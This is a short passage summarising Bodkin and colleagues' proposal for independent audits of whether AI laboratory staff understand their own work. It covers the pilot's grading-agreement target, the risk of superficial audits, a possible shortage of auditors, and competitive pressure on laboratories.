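Nobody has yet tried the full audits, and Bodkin and colleagues call their grading rules immature. In the pilot, they want two auditors who grade separately to agree at least 90 percent of the time. But if the auditors found no gaps, the pilot couldn't show whether the staff understood their work or the questions were too easy.

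Audits could be superficial. Bodkin and colleagues reply that qualified auditors with deep access to the code and its history can ask questions that rehearsed answers won't satisfy, and that short notice leaves little time to cram. They admit, however, that the field is small and that its organizations mostly rely on laboratories to grant them access, so there may not be enough such auditors. Not punishing individuals should make people more honest, but a team whose release is at stake still has a reason to hide gaps in its understanding.

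Laboratories might also weaken the audits to keep up with competitors. Bodkin and colleagues answer that independent auditors and public reports make this harder, and that managers have their own interest in knowing that their staff understand the work. They add that Anthropic and OpenAI have already agreed to admit independent evaluators with access like an employee's. However, neither company has agreed to have its staff's understanding tested, and a laboratory that pauses a release while its rivals continue puts itself at a disadvantage. Bodkin and colleagues accept that the strongest protection would be an outside requirement that binds all laboratories.
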